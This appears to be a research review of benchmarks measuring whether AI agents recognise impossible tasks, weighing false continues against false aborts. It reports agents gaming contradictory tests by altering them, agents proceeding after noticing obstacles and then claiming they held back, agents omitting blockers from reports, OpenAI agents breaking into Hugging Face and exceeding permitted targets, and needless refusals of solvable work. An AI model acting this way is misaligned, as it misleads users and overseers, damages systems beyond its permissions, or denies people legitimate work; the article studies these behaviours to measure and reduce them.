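The best replacement depends on why the person wanted to live so long. Someone who wants to see their grandchildren grow up may need only another 40 years, and the agent can help by suggesting they stop smoking or treat high blood pressure. Someone who wants to finish a project that will take centuries could train successors and leave them money. Someone who is afraid of dying might benefit more from talking to a friend or a therapist than from any plan for living longer. Someone who is curious about the distant future has no good substitute, and the agent should tell them so.

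## Testing whether AI agents recognise impossible tasks

To test whether an AI agent recognises impossible tasks, researchers mix tasks that nobody could complete with similar tasks that the agent can complete. They count how often it continues with an impossible task (a false continue) and how often it gives up on a solvable one (a false abort). In tests published since October 2025, most agents carried on with many of the impossible tasks, often after noticing the obstacle. Some tests counted only false continues, so they can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of giving up.

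### How to make a task impossible

A failed attempt doesn't show that a task is impossible, so researchers have to know the answer before the agent starts. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an automatic method, which is to take a solvable task and remove the tools it depends on. They used four existing collections of tasks in which an agent can use only the tools on a fixed list. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task and noted which tools each successful run used. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools that the three models used, the essential tools are the ones in all three sets:

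$$C = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3$$

Removing the tools in C gave them 1,036 impossible tasks from an original 2,327.

The method mislabels a task as impossible if all three models overlook another route. Two people checked 283 of the tasks labelled impossible and rejected 15, about 5 per cent. In one case the method had removed a dictionary, but the agent could still look the word up with a search engine. An agent with perfect judgement would therefore be scored as making a false continue on about one in twenty of these tasks.

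Formal models give more reliable labels. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 planning tasks described in ordinary English. Software could check every action against a formal model of the task, which was hidden from the AI systems. Ten of the tasks had no solution. One required a delivery to a city whose only truck had been removed, and another required a tower of blocks in which each block rests on the next in a circle. However, researchers can write a complete model only for fairly simple tasks.

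Researchers can also make instructions conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks that come with tests (small programs that check whether the code works) and changed the tests to contradict the written task description. For the larger tasks, they confirmed that the known correct solution failed the changed tests.

Shayegani and colleagues wrote 30 contradictory or infeasible desktop tasks by hand. One was to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, before YouTube existed. Fewer than half of the tasks are strictly impossible. An agent can turn off a firewall, for example, but doing so to improve security makes no sense.

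### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task that the agent should carry out and a version with one change that means it should refuse or ask a question. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Suppose an agent ignores what the task says and attempts each one with probability a. Even if all its attempts succeed, its chance of getting a pair right is

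$$a(1-a) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Any score well above 25 per cent therefore requires the agent to tell the two versions apart.

Models with similar scores for getting both versions right can still differ widely in how well they handle each version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 17 models tested, with 59.5 and 59.4 per cent of pairs right. Gemini was correct on 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4 per cent of those it should have declined, compared with 76.5 and 79.0 per cent for Claude. Gemini would therefore suit users who mind needless refusals more than harmful attempts, and Claude would suit users with the opposite priority.

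Researchers should also separate false aborts from ordinary failures. An agent that refuses a solvable task has misjudged it, while one that tries and fails may have judged it correctly. Cheng and colleagues reported only how many solvable tasks each model completed, so their results don't distinguish the two.

A test also needs a definition of recognising an obstacle. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave an agent credit on a blocked task only if it identified the obstacle, did not invent a result, took an agreed action to stop, and gave the right reason for stopping. They also checked that the agent itself had decided to stop. In one trial, the software around the model wrote every stop notice automatically, but a simpler scoring rule would still have given the model credit on 53 of 64 tasks.

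### When an essential tool is missing

Cheng and colleagues instructed nine models to judge whether they had the tools for a task before starting, and to reply "STOP" if they didn't. The false continue rate still ranged from 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The rates were highest on a set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99.1 per cent of the time. Those tasks take many steps, which may make a missing tool harder to notice at the start.

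Models that were good at completing solvable tasks were not always good at stopping when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most solvable tasks, 59.6 per cent on average, but carried on with 54.6 per cent of the impossible ones. Larger models stopped more reliably in the Qwen3.5 family but less reliably in the Llama 3.1 family.

Letting models reason before answering lowered the false continue rate by about 15 percentage points for two medium-sized Qwen models but raised it by about 5 points for the largest one. With reasoning, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, instead of just saying that it lacked the tool. Some users would prefer the longer answer, so part of the increase may reflect the strict scoring more than worse judgement.

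A false continue, in which a run carried on until it failed, used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as a run that stopped early, depending on the model.

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models, a planner that listed what the task required and an executor that then used the tools. The table compares the false continue rates of four models when they worked alone and when they acted as planners.

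| Model | Working alone | As planner for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes missing tools early, because the planner has to work out what the task needs before the executor acts.

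That explanation is plausible, but the two models that did worst alone did best as planners, which could also mean that they became too ready to stop. The pairs attempted only impossible tasks, so nobody knows how many solvable ones they would have refused. Cheng and colleagues calculated a combined score for the pairs, but they took the success rate on solvable tasks from the executor working alone, which assumes that the planner would never refuse one. The lowest rate, 2.6 per cent, is also below the roughly 5 per cent that an agent with perfect judgement should get because of the wrong labels, so that pair probably stopped on a few tasks that it could have completed.

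Some models carried on and produced an answer without the missing tool. Cheng and colleagues looked at 100 such cases and found that in 91 the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect the models had seen these public tasks and their answers during training. It is unclear how often the answers were right, because the study reports the same number of "correctly completed" impossible tasks as false continues for every model.

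### When no plan exists

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published their test in October 2026, but they used four older models that don't reason at length before answering: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They tested each model with six prompting methods and three kinds of agent software. In some runs, the system had to write a whole plan at once. In others, it acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, but an action that broke the rules ended the run.

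In 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, the systems recognised that the task was impossible only 32 times, or about 9 per cent. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, they wrongly claimed once that no plan existed. Their claims of impossibility were therefore right 32 times out of 33, but 13 of the 32 correct claims came from a single easy task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up.

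The agents that acted step by step rarely got far enough to discover the problem. About nine in ten of their failures on unsolvable tasks ended with an action that broke the rules. Across all the tasks, they checked the current situation before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Adding a second copy of the model to criticise each proposed action didn't help, and agents with a critic recognised none of the unsolvable tasks. The critic received only the information the agent already had and couldn't inspect anything for itself.

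Earlier results were similar. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) gave open models 2,296 small workflow problems, such as arranging a business trip, and found that all the models had difficulty identifying the problems that no plan could solve. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a study in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking problems. Newer models may do much better, but these studies don't test them.

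### Noticing the obstacle and carrying on

An agent can work out that a task is impossible and still attempt it. Shayegani and colleagues found several examples in their October 2025 study of nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In one, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to create a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk and told it to pause and reflect before each step. The model wrote that the request was unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked for it.

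On the 30 contradictory or infeasible tasks, the models set out to do what the user had asked 87.4 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 70 per cent, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 96.6 per cent. The models carried out the request in full only 28.9 per cent of the time, partly because many of the requests were impossible. The AI judge that scored the runs agreed with human judges on about 94 per cent of a sample.

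Instructing the models to think about context or to reflect before acting helped. The reflection prompt lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4 from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent across all 90 tasks, which also included harmful and ambiguous requests. But the test had no matching set of sensible tasks, so the prompt might also have made the models refuse ordinary work.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.5 noticed that a task was blocked with how often it stopped. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. In 64 blocked tasks that the agent attempted by typing commands, it identified the obstacle 54 times but met all the conditions for a correct response only 26 times.

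They then used an automatic search to improve the agent's instructions and the software that controls it, without changing the model. When the search rewarded only correct stopping, the agent went from handling 45.3 per cent of the blocked tasks used in the search correctly to 93.8 per cent. In a separate experiment with shop customer-service tasks, they tested the modified agent on 32 new blocked tasks and their 32 solvable counterparts. It handled 8 of the blocked tasks correctly, no more than before, and completed only 9 of the solvable ones, down from 19.

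A search that rewarded both stopping and succeeding avoided that loss. The resulting agent completed 19 of the 32 solvable tasks, gave up on none of them, and handled 10 of the blocked tasks correctly. Each task was run only once, so the gain from 8 to 10 could easily be chance. None of these agents correctly handled any of the 11 new tasks in which the obstacle appeared only after work had begun.

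Asking the agent to reconsider may be an easy way to catch some mistakes. In the shop tasks, one neutral question led it to correct 58 per cent of its wrong judgements about feasibility and to abandon only 2.5 per cent of its right ones. In the command-line tasks, the same question fixed none of the runs that had gone wrong.

The order of actions matters too. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool's output had included that reason.

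Liu and colleagues also sorted the responses to every task that an agent should have declined:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and explained why, or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back but didn't tell the user about the problem | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without mentioning a problem | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last group is the smallest but probably the most harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage.

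Besides impossible goals, these tasks include requests with missing details and actions too risky to take without permission. The models did best on tasks with missing tools, getting 67 per cent of pairs right on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.7 per cent. The average was only 33 per cent on tasks with conflicting constraints and 28 per cent on tasks with conflicting evidence. An agent that reliably detects missing tools may therefore still fail to detect contradictions.

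### Passing a test that nobody can pass honestly

In the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in October 2025, the changed tests contradict the task description, which the agents are instructed to follow. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, for example by altering the tests or by writing code that satisfies them without doing the task described.

Zhong and colleagues worded the instructions to discourage cheating, but GPT-5 still cheated on 76 per cent of software repairs in one set, where a single test contradicted the description. It cheated on 54 per cent in another set, where the tests also contradicted each other.

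The wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating in simpler programming tasks. When told only to write the function and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. When it was also told to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, the rate fell to 1 per cent. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

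Zhong and colleagues got better results on those repairs when they let the agent end a run by flagging the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option only slightly reduced success on the original, solvable tasks, so the models weren't flagging everything.

A low cheating rate doesn't prove that an agent recognises impossible tasks, because an agent that keeps submitting honest code until it runs out of attempts also has a cheating rate of zero. A fuller test would report how often each agent cheated, flagged the problem or kept trying.

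### What newer models do

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's investigation listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one of the patterns that contributed to the break-in.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. In results published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, when tested without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. This improvement doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra recognised which tasks were impossible, since a model can stay within its limits while still working on an impossible task.

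Agents' reporting of obstacles has not improved in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Developers need to measure these omissions separately from whether an agent stays within its limits, because a user can't act on an obstacle the agent never mentions.

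The paired tests by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used models no newer than GPT-5.5, so their figures aren't estimates for GPT-6.2 Astra. That model may be much better at recognising impossible tasks, or it may have the same difficulty with obstacles that appear late.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tasks are impossible because a tool is missing or the instructions conflict. Few require the general knowledge an agent would need to reject a plan for living a million years. The closest examples, such as the 46-year-old YouTube video, are in Shayegani and colleagues' test, but there are too few to show how well agents handle such goals in general.

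Many of the tests also give the agent a strong hint. Cheng and colleagues told every model to assess feasibility first, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues explained how to declare a task unsolvable. An ordinary user who asks for a 20,000 GB partition gives no such hint. Researchers should run the same tasks with and without these instructions to see how much an agent notices unprompted.

A fixed list of tools makes the tests easier to score but less realistic. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that can search for new tools may find a workaround for the missing one. Researchers then have to establish whether any workaround exists, which is much harder than checking whether a tool is on a list.

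Impossible tasks are also probably much rarer in everyday use than in these tests. Let r be the share of tasks that are impossible, F the false continue rate and A the false abort rate. When the agent gives up on a task, the chance that the task really is impossible is

$$\frac{r(1-F)}{r(1-F) + (1-r)A}$$

Suppose an agent has a false continue rate of 20 per cent and a false abort rate of 5 per cent. If half of its tasks are impossible, it is right 94 per cent of the times it gives up. If only 2 per cent are impossible, it is right 25 per cent of the time, because out of every 1,000 tasks it gives up wrongly on 49 and rightly on 16. A false abort rate that looks harmless in a test can therefore make an agent's reports of impossibility unreliable when few tasks are impossible, and researchers need many solvable tasks to measure that rate accurately.

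Finally, the tests classify each task as either possible or impossible, so they don't show whether an agent can judge how likely success is. Researchers could test this by changing one number in an otherwise identical task. For example, the library's two scanners can process at most 1.32 million pages during June's opening hours. An agent should accept a request to scan 300,000 pages and reject one for 3 million. For amounts just under the limit, it should say that success is unlikely and explain why. Researchers could then see at how many pages each agent starts to call the goal impossible, and whether it gives opening hours as the reason.
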